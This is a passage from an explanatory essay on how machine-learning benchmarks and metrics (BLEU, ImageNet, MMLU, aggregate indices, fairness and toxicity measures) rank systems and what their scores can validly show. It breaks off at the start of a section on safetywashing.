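None of this explains why so many papers reported BLEU alone, since they could have added a second metric without losing any comparisons. In an example from Marie and colleagues, a NiuTrans system beat one from Tohoku University and its partners by 1.1 BLEU points in the 2020 WMT competition for Japanese to English. Most papers would have treated that gap as proof that the NiuTrans system was better, but the two systems' chrF scores were nearly equal, and human judges ranked the Tohoku system first.

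A single researcher usually gained little from using a second metric. Across all of Microsoft's pairs, chrF agreed with people only one percentage point more often than BLEU. The neural metrics were much better, but they arrived near the end of the period and did not cover every language. Until then, a researcher who gave up BLEU would have lost easy comparisons and risked a reviewer's suspicion for slightly better accuracy. Human evaluation would have made a large difference, but it was expensive.

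### Did it hold the field back?

When researchers use a metric to choose between systems, they can discard good ones without leaving any record of the mistake. Suppose engineers build 100 new models, 60 of which are better than the current one, but BLEU rises for only 45 of those 60. If the engineers ask people to rate only the models with higher BLEU scores, nobody will find out that the other 15 were better, and BLEU will seem to agree with human judgment more often than it does.

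Kocmi and colleagues looked for this pattern at Microsoft, where developers had used BLEU this way. They compared two groups of system pairs in which human judges saw a significant difference. In 161 pairs, both systems were Microsoft's own, and developers had already used BLEU to screen the newer one. In the other 246, one system came from another company and there had been no such screening. BLEU's rankings matched the judges' in 99.4% of the first group and 90.7% of the second, while COMET's matched in 98.1% and 98.4%. They infer that BLEU had probably led Microsoft to reject models that people would have preferred.

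The paper's abstract states this as a finding, but the main text calls it "indirect evidence", which is more accurate. In the first group, BLEU ranked two more of the 161 pairs correctly than COMET did. Eleven of the twelve metrics scored above 95% there, so the pairs in that group may have been easy to rank. A proper test would ask people to rate the rejected models, but the study did not include those models.

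The figures also partly support BLEU, because the judges agreed with it in 160 of the 161 filtered pairs. A rise in BLEU therefore very seldom led Microsoft to a clearly worse model. If BLEU did harm, it probably caused good models to be overlooked rather than bad ones to be chosen. That is closer to the 2006 cases, in which BLEU underrated good systems, than to the example of the shuffled sentences.

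### The case for BLEU

BLEU is most reliable when one system is much better than another, as the third row of the Microsoft table shows. Its defenders can therefore reasonably argue that it was useful while translation systems were poor and improving quickly. Developers then mostly needed to know whether a change had helped a lot, and they could find out within minutes by using BLEU. Callison-Burch and colleagues listed its failures but thought its advantages were "still very strong" for this reason.

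The argument works better for developers than for the field as a whole. The Microsoft systems were all neural and dated from 2018 or later, so they aren't evidence of how BLEU performed in its first decade. For German to English between 2007 and 2012, Reiter lists correlations from 0.12 to 0.67, all below his threshold. These may understate how well BLEU worked, because they compare rankings, which penalizes a metric as much for swapping two nearly equal systems as for swapping two very different ones. But the early field also included rule-based systems, and BLEU was a bad way to compare them with statistical ones. BLEU could track large gains within the statistical approach without showing that this approach deserved so much of the field's effort.

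The evidence suggests that BLEU is unreliable for comparing systems of similar quality, whether they are weak or strong. In 2019, WMT's organisers found that for several language pairs, metric scores matched human judgements less closely when only the top systems were compared. That finding could support a defence of BLEU as a metric that worked until systems became too good for it. But Mathur and colleagues checked groups of four or eight systems all the way down the rankings and found unstable correlations among weak systems as well as strong ones. Chance can decide much of the order when systems are similar. With only 10 or 15 systems per language pair, there is too little data to show whether their quality also affects BLEU's reliability.

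### Learned metrics and the same problem

Most of the metrics now proposed to replace BLEU are learned. COMET, for example, takes the original text, the system's output and a human reference, and predicts the rating a person would give the output. Because it does not depend on exact matches, it can give credit for a paraphrase. Kocmi and colleagues found that it kept its lead on languages and subjects missing from the ratings used to train it.

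Recent results do not point to a single successor to BLEU. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, 2025) reports that large language models did well at ranking whole translation systems, while established metrics that use a human reference did better on individual passages. Performing well across a wide range of languages remained a major challenge. The contest announced by WMT (2026) puts more weight on judging translations in context. But researchers may not adopt a metric even if it wins these contests. Mathur and colleagues note that other metrics had beaten BLEU in every round up to 2019, yet most papers kept using BLEU.

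Developers can tune systems to a learned metric just as they tuned earlier ones to BLEU. In one method, a system produces many candidate translations and keeps the one that a learned metric scores highest. Another method, minimum Bayes risk decoding, keeps the candidate that a metric scores as most similar to the others. Either method can produce better translations, but the chosen candidate may be one that the metric overrates. A ranking based on a similar metric will then exaggerate the improvement, which is an example of Goodhart's law.

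*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025), by the organisers of WMT's main translation competition, warns that its automatic ranking may be biased towards systems that use such methods, and says that the official ranking will rely on human evaluation. The warning does not include an estimate of how large any such bias is. Measuring it would take an experiment like the one with Systran in 2006, in which people rate both systems that were tuned on a metric and systems that were not.

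Learned metrics are also harder to interpret than BLEU, because it is difficult to see why a neural network rated one translation above another, whereas anyone can see which words raised a BLEU score. In 2021, Kocmi and colleagues worried that a translation system might share training data, or even a pretrained model, with the metric that scores it. They considered asking each research group to choose a different main metric in advance, so that one metric's faults would not affect everyone's research. They decided against it because researchers might pick whichever metric confirmed their results. Instead, they recommended that everyone use COMET, with chrF as a check.

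That advice would again give the field one dominant metric. Their other recommendation, that researchers publish their systems' translations along with the scores, would make that metric easier to abandon. Anyone could then score the old translations with a new metric, so researchers who switched could still compare their results with earlier work.

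## Can a benchmark guide research if its scores are inaccurate?

A benchmark can guide research even if its scores are wrong, as long as it ranks systems correctly. A researcher choosing between two methods needs to know which is better, and an error that lowers both scores equally doesn't change that. In image recognition, there is good evidence that the order of models holds even when their scores are inaccurate. The evidence is weaker for language models, whose builders train them on different data, and for indices that combine many tests.

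### New test sets for old models

By 2018, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same public test images for almost ten years. This breaks a standard rule of statistics, because people who keep checking their work against one test set will eventually adopt changes that help only on those images. The high scores on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 might therefore have overstated how accurate the classifiers were on new images.

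Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building second test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, following the original procedures as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar period, gave online workers the original labelling instructions, and kept 10,000 images, ten for each category. For CIFAR-10, they drew 2,000 images from the larger collection behind the original, which two graduate students on the team labelled. They tested a decade's worth of models on the new images.

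Every model's accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The table shows five of the ImageNet models.

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

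The models' ranking hardly changed on the new images, except among models that had been nearly equal. PNASNet's original lead over NASNet-A, for example, was 0.4 points, which is within the range of chance, and it disappeared. A gain of several points on ImageNet was therefore good evidence of a better model, but a new record by a fraction of a point was not.

A straight line describes the ImageNet results well:

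new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test images would score about 57.5% on the new ones, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%, so a ten-point gain on the old test became a gain of about eleven points on the new one. Later models therefore lost slightly less accuracy than earlier ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers had merely fitted their models to the old test, because later models came after more tuning and should then have lost the most. Recht and colleagues concede that reusing the old test could still have inflated all the scores by a similar amount.

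Recht and colleagues think the main cause was the choice of images. Each worker saw a grid of photographs and picked those that showed a given object. The share of workers who picked an image was its selection frequency. The researchers made three test sets from the same pool, removing wrong labels from each. On the images that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test. On images with selection frequencies like those in the original, it was 11.8 points lower. This difference of about 14 points is as large as the full range of accuracy among nearly all the post-AlexNet convolutional networks they tested. A claim that a model recognises 83% of objects therefore depends on how often workers picked the test images, which few readers would think to ask about.

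### Why the order can hold

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how scores can fall without changing the order. Each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill. If the difficulties follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, a classifier with skill *s* has

accuracy = Φ((*s* − *μ*) / √(*σ*² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which converts any number into a share between 0 and 1. Suppose that all images are equally difficult, so *σ* is 0, and that two classifiers have skills of 1 and 0.5. If the difficulty is 0, they score 84% and 69%. If it rises to 0.5, they score 69% and 50%. The better classifier now has the score that the weaker one had before, but it is still ahead, because in this model more skill always means higher accuracy.

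They present this as an illustration rather than the true explanation, but it does show that a stable ranking depends on one kind of skill deciding the results. If one classifier were better at dogs and another at street signs, a test with more street signs could reverse their ranking. Image classifiers may have been unusually alike in what they were good at. Recht and colleagues noticed that the convolutional networks made many of the same mistakes on CIFAR-10.

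### A deliberately different dataset

The new ImageNet test still used the same categories and source of photographs as the original. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) asked whether the field would have favoured the same designs if it had spent those years competing on a very different dataset.

Olawale Salaudeen and Moritz Hardt built a dataset called ImageNot with ImageNet's dimensions, 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, and tried to make everything else different. They excluded ImageNet's categories and took the pictures from a huge collection that other researchers had gathered from the web. A program selected each picture because its caption resembled the dictionary definition of the category, and no person checked the labels, so many were wrong. They then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch, including AlexNet and a much later vision transformer, and allowed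 each the same amount of tuning.

Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But the nine designs ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets, and each improved on its predecessors by about the same proportion. Salaudeen and Hardt suggest that researchers could have made the same improvements using ImageNot, despite its noisy labels.

The experiment tests only half of that suggestion. The nine designs were famous because they had done well on ImageNet. A design that would have excelled on ImageNot but did badly on ImageNet would probably have been dropped, and so left out of the nine. The result is therefore good evidence that the designs that succeeded on ImageNet deserved to, but much weaker evidence that researchers were right to drop the others. Microsoft's records of BLEU had the same gap, since nobody had rated the translation models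 that were rejected because of their BLEU scores.

Changing the metric also makes little difference to how models rank. The ImageNet contest counted an answer as correct if the official label was among a model's five guesses. This rule is crude because, by one estimate, about 20% of ImageNet's images have several plausible labels. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that a model shown a dog sitting on a street might make five reasonable guesses, such as three breeds of dog, "mailbox" and "street sign", and still be marked wrong. Yet they report that models keep largely the same order whether researchers allow five guesses, allow one, or accept several labels per image. The metric does affect the size of the gaps between models.

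In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt concludes that model rankings are "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". His version of the iron rule accepts any method that improves benchmark performance, and it requires only a reliable ranking.

A ranking can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. If the hospital collects more skin images with the same share of cancers, System A, which labels everything benign, will again score higher on accuracy than System B. Researchers who follow that ranking will keep moving away from what patients need.

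### Direction and level

In *Compass and certificate*, the Stanford computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo argues that defenders and critics of benchmarks are often talking about different uses of the same score. Defenders use it to see which of two systems is better, which Koyejo compares to reading a compass. Critics object when people treat it as a certificate that a system is good enough for some purpose.

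Koyejo traces the distinction to Michael Scriven, who wrote in 1967 about evaluating school curricula. Scriven separated formative evaluation, done during development to improve something, from summative evaluation, done at the end to judge whether it works. A publisher might try two drafts of a mathematics course on a few classes to decide which to develop further. The school board that buys the course wants to know whether pupils who finish it can do the mathematics. A test that is too easy may still show the publisher which draft is better, but a board that relies on its scores will overestimate what pupils can do.

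The skin-cancer systems would have the same problem. Suppose a developer raises System B's recall from 90% to 94%, and the hospital's new cameras then lower the recall of both versions by 12 points. The developer was right to keep the new version, since it still detects more cancers than the old one, but a hospital that expected it to miss 3 cancers in 50 will see it miss 9.

A mistake also harms different people in each case. A research team that follows a misleading score may waste a training run, but it chose to take that risk. When a system passes a test it should have failed, the people harmed usually had no part in the testing. Koyejo thinks regulators have the hardest task, because they can't try a product on their own staff before committing to it, as a company can. They often have to rely on other people's evidence, and some of those people were trying to meet the regulator's requirements.

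Developers sometimes need accurate scores as well as a correct ranking, such as when a team sets its own pass mark, and an outside buyer who wants only the best of three products may need just the ranking. For Koyejo, the real error is using a number produced for one purpose for another without new evidence. He also warns against reading too much into Recht and colleagues' result, which shows that rankings can hold on a harder test of the same kind, but not that they always will.

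### Unequal preparation

All entrants in the ImageNet contest could train on the same data, as in DARPA's speech contests. Salaudeen and Hardt likewise trained all nine designs on the same set of ImageNot images. But language model developers choose their own training data, often without disclosing it, and some include more material that prepares their models for the tests than others do.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean training a model on the kind of task a benchmark tests. This differs from contamination, in which the test questions themselves appear in the training data. They don't regard it as cheating, just as a student who works through old exam papers has not stolen this year's paper. But a model that has had this practice may outscore a more capable one, as a student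 who has practised may outscore one who knows more.

They compared 56 base models, which are language models that have learned to predict text but that nobody has yet tuned for conversation. The tests were MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after it, when developers' reports began to mention exercises resembling test questions. To compare models of different sizes fairly, they fitted this equation:

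*A* = *α* × max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r*

*A* is a model's accuracy, *C* is the computation used to train it, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing. *c* marks the point at which a model starts to do better than guessing, and *α* is how quickly accuracy rises after that. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' average advantage at the same computation.

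That advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same extra training, or fine-tuning, and tested it again. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved greatly, the newer ones much less, and the advantage almost vanished.

To check this explanation, the researchers took only older models and tested each one with and without the practice. Practice alone produced a gap much like the one between older and newer models. When the researchers then trained both versions of each model further on the same material, that gap closed too.

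| Difference in accuracy | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models over older ones | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Older models with practice over the same models without it | 8.6 | 22.3 |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Another experiment suggests that the newer models had learned how to take the test rather than memorised its answers. The ARC and HellaSwag benchmarks normally score a model by which of four answers it rates as the most likely continuation of the question, and newer models had no clear advantage in that format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead listed the four answers and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models did better than the older ones on the same questions.

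Equal fine-tuning therefore restores some of the fairness of the ImageNet contest without retraining the models from scratch. Someone who wants a model to answer exam questions today should still use the unadjusted score, because they benefit from the practice the model has had. But a researcher deciding which training method to build on should use the adjusted score, which on this evidence would have shown much less progress after November 2023. Outsiders can apply the correction only to models they can fine-tune, and the 56 models here had at most 70 billion parameters, so the study does not show how much of the largest commercial systems' lead comes from practice.

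### The choice of tasks

Even when models are equally prepared, their ranking can depend on which tasks are used to test them. Dehghani and colleagues (2021) call this the benchmark lottery. They showed that choosing different tasks from several widely used sets could substantially change how methods compared. A method may look superior partly because it suits the tasks that happened to become standard. Companies can also make their models look better by choosing which results to announce.

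An invented example shows the problem and what happens when someone tries to solve it by combining the tasks. Models A, B and C take tests in coding, mathematics and law, and a fourth model, D, joins them later. The models are ranked on each test, starting with 1 for the best, and tied models each get the average of the places they occupy.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Law | Average rank without D | Average rank with D |
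|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 1.50 | 1.83 |
| B | 75 | 65 | 75 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| C | 40 | 30 | 60 | 2.83 | 3.17 |
| D | 20 | 10 | 65 | – | 3.33 |

A benchmark of coding and maths would put A first, while one of maths and law would put B first. Using all three tests seems fairer, and A then has a better average rank than B. Suppose model D is added, which is the worst in coding, in maths and overall, but slightly better than A in law. A drops one place in law while B stays where it was, so B takes the overall lead even though neither model, nor any of their scores, has changed.

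Elections have the same difficulty, with voters in place of tasks and candidates in place of models. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more candidates, no method of merging rankings into one can always meet three reasonable conditions. First, if every voter ranks A above B, the result should too. Second, the order of A and B in the result should depend only on how voters rank those two. Third, no single voter should always determine the result. Average rank fails the second condition, as adding D shows.

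According to *Beyond Arrow* (2026), Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks and found a trade-off between diversity and stability. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, adding a model cannot change the order of the others, but there is little reason to have more than one task. The more the tasks' rankings differ, the more the combined ranking can depend on irrelevant changes. Hardt writes that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top models, so he does not think these benchmarks have the stable rankings of the ImageNet years.

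Averaging the scores instead of the ranks would stop D from affecting the order of A and B. A averages 70 and B averages 71.7, regardless of what else is tested. But the result would then depend on how widely each test spreads its scores. B is ahead because it leads by 15 points in law. If a narrower marking scale reduced that lead to 7 points, A would come first, even though every test would still rank the two in the same order.

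Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, criticise average scores and propose borrowing rules from voting theory. Each rule gives up at least one of Arrow's conditions, unless the results have a helpful structure. *Beyond Arrow* uses MMLU results to illustrate one such structure, called single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be placed along a single line so that, on every task, models rank lower the further they are to either side of the top-ranked model. A majority vote between each pair of models then produces a consistent order. A benchmark's organisers can check whether its results have this structure.

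### How one index changes its parts

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which an independent testing company publishes and journalists often cite, is a weighted average of this kind. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 of the index, introduced in November 2026, combines nine tests in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each of which counts for 25%. In coding, for example, a test of changes to real software projects counts for 15% and a test of tasks done by typing commands counts for 10%.

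Those weights reflect a judgment about what matters. Someone who wants a model only for legal research has no reason to give coding a quarter of the total, just as the hospital had no reason to count a missed cancer and a false alarm equally.

Artificial Analysis has dealt with one version of the newcomer problem. Its test of long office projects, which makes up 15% of its index, uses Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by their results against one another. These ratings can shift whenever a new model joins, so the company freezes each model's rating when it first enters the index. It then subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to get a share between 0 and 1. A rating of 1,500 becomes 0.5 and adds 7.5 points to the model's index score, although the company reserves the right to change the scale.

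Artificial Analysis revised its list of tests five times between January and October 2026. In September it removed GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had saturated it. In the same announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) said it was adding private test sets "to prevent gaming". By the end of October, it had dropped one of the three tests it introduced in January and kept only revised versions of the other two. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) writes that raising scores is expensive but well understood, whereas "knowing what to hill-climb is hard".

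Whenever Artificial Analysis replaces tests in its benchmark, the new scores can't be compared with the old ones. The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked* reported that the best score fell from 73 to about 50 when version 4.0 replaced three older tests. In August 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 63, and in late October its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, led a newer version with 58. That drop doesn't show that Anthropic's models got worse. Rankings are more stable when the changes are small. When the company updated one test and some of its grading software in August, it found that scores rose slightly and rankings stayed "largely consistent" (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

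Version 5 was a much larger change, and it altered the gaps between models' scores. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the leader's advantage over the best open-weight model, one whose developer lets anyone download it, grew from 3 points to 12. The 12-point gap is to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which its developer had announced but not yet released. The best models already available to download were 26 points behind.

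IT之家 attributes the wider gap to private questions, which now carry 60% of the weight and which developers cannot practise on directly. Another possible explanation is that the new version also gives more weight to long practical tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. Testing the same models on public and private questions of the same type would distinguish between the two explanations.

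No model leads on all nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 is first on three, including the software projects, and GPT-6 Astra is first on two science tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, 12 points behind overall, has the best result on command-line tasks. The overall ranking could mislead a team that needs a model for command-line work, even if every score were accurate.

Artificial Analysis now publishes a separate Progress Index for comparisons over time. It places the main language models released since November 2022 on one continuous scale, so that readers don't mistake the effects of changing the tests for changes in the models. Artificial Analysis still uses its Intelligence Index as the main measure of which current model is ahead.

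## Can a score stand for understanding, fairness or safety?

A score can stand for a quality such as understanding or safety only if there is evidence, beyond the score itself, that the test measures that quality. A reliable ranking does not provide that evidence, and designers of language-model benchmarks often give little or none. Fairness and ethics are even harder to measure because people disagree about what the words mean, so anyone who picks a metric has to favor one meaning over others.

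### Construct validity

Psychologists met this problem when they began testing for traits they couldn't observe directly. An engineer can check a thermometer in boiling water, but a psychologist has no sample of pure anxiety to check a questionnaire against. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed checking the questionnaire against a theory instead. They called the trait a "construct" and the web of predictions linking it to observable things a "nomological network". A theory of anxiety might predict that scores rise before an exam and fall after successful treatment. If they do, both the questionnaire and the theory gain support. If they don't, the questionnaire, the theory or the experiment could be at fault, and a single result seldom shows which.

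Four years later, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned part of this idea into a procedure. Two tests of the same trait should agree closely even if one is a questionnaire and the other an interview, which psychologists call convergent validity. Tests of different traits should agree less, which they call discriminant validity. If an anxiety questionnaire agrees more closely with an ambition questionnaire than with an anxiety interview, the questionnaires probably reflect how people fill in questionnaires.

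In 1989, Samuel Messick of the Educational Testing Service widened the idea of validity, treating it as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions and actions based on a score. He also held that the consequences of using a test bear on its validity. For example, if a garage hires mechanics by a reading test and turns away skilled people who learned English late, that suggests the test measures something the job doesn't need.

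Critics such as James Popham agreed that consequences matter but thought calling them part of validity confuses two questions, whether a score is accurate and whether anyone should use it. Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) excluded consequences from validity entirely. On their account, a test is valid if the trait it is meant to measure exists and differences in that trait cause differences in the scores, so a valid test could still do a lot of harm.

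Messick and Borsboom disagree less than they seem to, because Messick counted a bad consequence against validity only when it came from a flaw in the measurement. BLEU probably led developers to discard good translation systems, likely in part because it gives no credit for synonyms. Both would want to know about those systems, but Messick would count the harm against the use of BLEU, while Borsboom would say it merely revealed that BLEU was a poor measure of translation quality from the start.

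### From a word to a number

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring contested concepts such as ideology and democracy. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2024) and *Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (2025), Hanna Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers should borrow social scientists' methods. GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, can illustrate the four levels of their framework.

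The background concept is everything that people mean by a word. "Mathematical reasoning", for example, covers both a mathematician's proof and a shopper working out a discount. The systematised concept is a definition narrow enough to test, which for GSM8K is solving school problems that take several steps of basic arithmetic. The measurement instrument is the questions and the marking rule, which accepts an answer only if it exactly matches the correct one. The measurements are the results of applying the instrument to a model. Researchers then check whether the measurements support claims about the concept, and may have to revise the definition or the questions.

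*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of check to GSM8K. The benchmark's designers said its problems are hard because they require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the single score doesn't show which of these a model lacks. Models can also make arithmetic errors. The designers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark, so two teams' scores may differ only because one team gave its model a calculator. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same type, which suggests that some of the original questions were in their training data.

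Bean and colleagues still judge GSM8K to be a generally valid test of school mathematics, but they are less comfortable with treating it as a test of logical reasoning. In Wallach's terms, the test fits the systematised concept fairly well, and the problem arises when someone reports the result as a measure of the background concept.

### Tests of general ability

Raji and colleagues argue that a benchmark cannot measure general ability because any collection of tasks is finite and somebody chose it. They compare such a benchmark to a museum that cannot hold everything for the same reason. The museum comes from a 1974 Sesame Street book, which also gave their paper its title. In the book, Grover visits a museum of everything in the whole wide world and finds the outdoors behind a door marked "Everything Else".

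Raji and colleagues discuss ImageNet, which its leader Fei-Fei Li later described as an attempt to map the entire world of objects, and GLUE, a suite of language tests whose designers presented it as an evaluation of general-purpense language understanding. They expect the tasks in a real test of general ability to be chosen systematically or from a theory of that ability. They think the designers of these benchmarks mostly used what was easily available. DARPA's earlier speech contests avoided this problem because they tested the job DARPA wanted done, which was transcribing speech.

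Raji and colleagues grant that a benchmark suite like GLUE could in principle test something specific: whether what a model learns about language from one task helps it with another.

Later results suggest that such tests have more in common than the comparison with Grover's museum implies. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. A single dimension, running roughly from weak models to strong ones, accounted for about 71% of the variation in scores. A model's result on one test is therefore a good clue to its results on the others.

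But this does not show that the shared dimension is understanding. Among models not yet tuned for conversation, position on this dimension had a 96.5% rank correlation with the computing power used in training. A high position may mean that the developer spent a lot on training and that the model will do well on similar tests. Raji's objection still applies to anyone who gives the dimension a grander name, such as "understanding", without further evidence.

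### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how often designers provide such evidence, Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences. They searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. A language model then screened out off-topic articles, leaving 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers kept 445 of these and answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was for, how its designers chose the tasks and what they claimed.

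Most of the articles (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, as with "harmlessness". That leaves only about four in ten benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% gave uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

Some designers chose questions mainly because they were easy to get, and in 12.3% of the benchmarks this was the only method of selection. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The exam uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it is a poor guide to how well the model handles larger numbers.

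Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Even a designer's argument that the test reflected what users want counted as evidence.

These figures describe what designers reported, so a paper that offers no evidence may still contain a good test. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the best known. When two reviewers coded the same article, their chance-corrected agreement was moderate (0.52), so small differences between the percentages mean little.

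### Different conclusions need different evidence

Freiesleben and Zezulka offer a partial defence of benchmarks against this kind of criticism. Like Messick, they treat validity as a property of a conclusion drawn from a score, so nobody can say whether a benchmark is valid without first stating the conclusion. They distinguish five kinds of conclusion, which the table applies to System B, the skin-image system that found 90% of the cancers in its test.

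| Kind of inference | Conclusion about System B | What must also be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It will find about 90% of cancers in similar images | The test images are independent of the system, representative and numerous |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other collections of skin images | Results hold across datasets and metrics |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at diagnosing skin cancer | The images, labels and metric capture what diagnosis involves |
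| Predictability | No system could do much better | Researchers tried varied methods, had enough data and recorded the relevant facts |
| Decision | The hospital should use it | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups and has no harmful wider effects |

More ambitious conclusions need more evidence. For ImageNet, Freiesleben and Zezulka find much better support for conclusions about how models rank than for conclusions about how accurately they classify images in general. One reason is that a model gets full marks for an image if any of its five guesses is correct, even if it labels a picture of a miniature schnauzer as a miniature schnauzer, a tiger, a pirate, a shovel and a fan.

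Low scores also need careful interpretation. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers entered 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using surveys that had followed more than 4,200 families for 15 years. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship and 0.03 for whether someone would be laid off. To conclude that nobody can predict such outcomes, researchers would also have to show that more families, other methods or questions missing from the survey would not have improved the predictions.

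The table's last row brings back Messick's concern with consequences, but applies it to the decision to use a system and treats the score's accuracy as a separate matter, which Popham could accept. One practical weakness of the scheme is that a benchmark's designers can defend a modest conclusion about rankings while others cite the score to support a much bigger one, which nobody in particular is responsible for checking.

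### Rival ideas of fairness

People may disagree about the systematised concept of fairness itself. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans, and two groups have 100 applicants each. In the first group 80 people would repay, and in the second 40 would. A system with perfect foresight lends to exactly those people and makes no mistakes in either group. But it fails demographic parity, a common fairness metric that requires equal approval rates, because it approves 80% of one group and 40% of the other. The bank could meet that requirement by approving 60 people in each group, but it would then turn away 20 people in the first group who would have repaid and lend to 20 in the second who wouldn't.

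Better engineering cannot remove this conflict. Let *p* be the share of a group who would repay, *t* the share of those people whom the system approves, and *f* the share of people who would default whom it approves anyway. The group's approval rate is

*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*

Suppose a lending system approves the same share *t* of people who will repay, and the same share *f* of people who will default, in two groups. If the groups repay at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, their approval rates differ by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*t* − *f*). When the repayment rates differ, the approval rates are equal only if *t* equals *f*, so that the system approves people who will default as often as people who will repay. A useful lending system therefore cannot have both equal approval rates and equal error rates when the groups repay at different rates. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) points out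 that reporting every fairness metric does not resolve this conflict, because the bank still has to decide which numbers are acceptable.

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argue that disputes over such metrics are often disputes about what fairness is. Someone who favours equal approval rates may think that past injustice produced the gap in repayment and that a bank should not pass it on. Someone who favours equal error rates may think that people in the same financial position deserve the same treatment, whatever their group. These are rival moral views, and the bank could not determine which is right by collecting more loan records.

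### One tool's idea of toxicity

Researchers can also adopt an answer to such a question that nobody has argued for. RealToxicityPrompts, which Samuel Gehman and colleagues released in 2020, contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A researcher asks a language model to continue them and scores the continuations with Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how likely readers are to find a comment toxic. A continuation counts as toxic if it scores at least 0.5.

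For its Perspective tool, Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. That definition suits a newspaper moderating its comment section. It fits language models less well, since a polite paragraph arguing that some group deserves fewer rights could score low and a friendly one with a swear word could score high. But Perspective was cheap and already built, and using it let researchers compare their results. If a paper reports no other measure, "less toxic" means only that Perspective rated the text lower, whatever the researchers or their readers had in mind.

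Johannes Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) that simple methods easily reduced language models' toxicity scores on a tool called Perspective, but made the models worse at handling text about marginalised groups and text in those groups' dialects. When Perspective still rated an altered model's output as highly toxic, human raters often disagreed. Perspective had been a reasonable guide to toxicity in the original models, but it became a worse one as researchers removed the text it recognised best.

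### Safety and capability

By analogy with "greenwashing", "safetywashing" means presenting ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues looked for benchmarks that make this easy. They used the dimension that runs from weak models to strong ones to give each model a capabilities score:

capabilities score of model *i* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ

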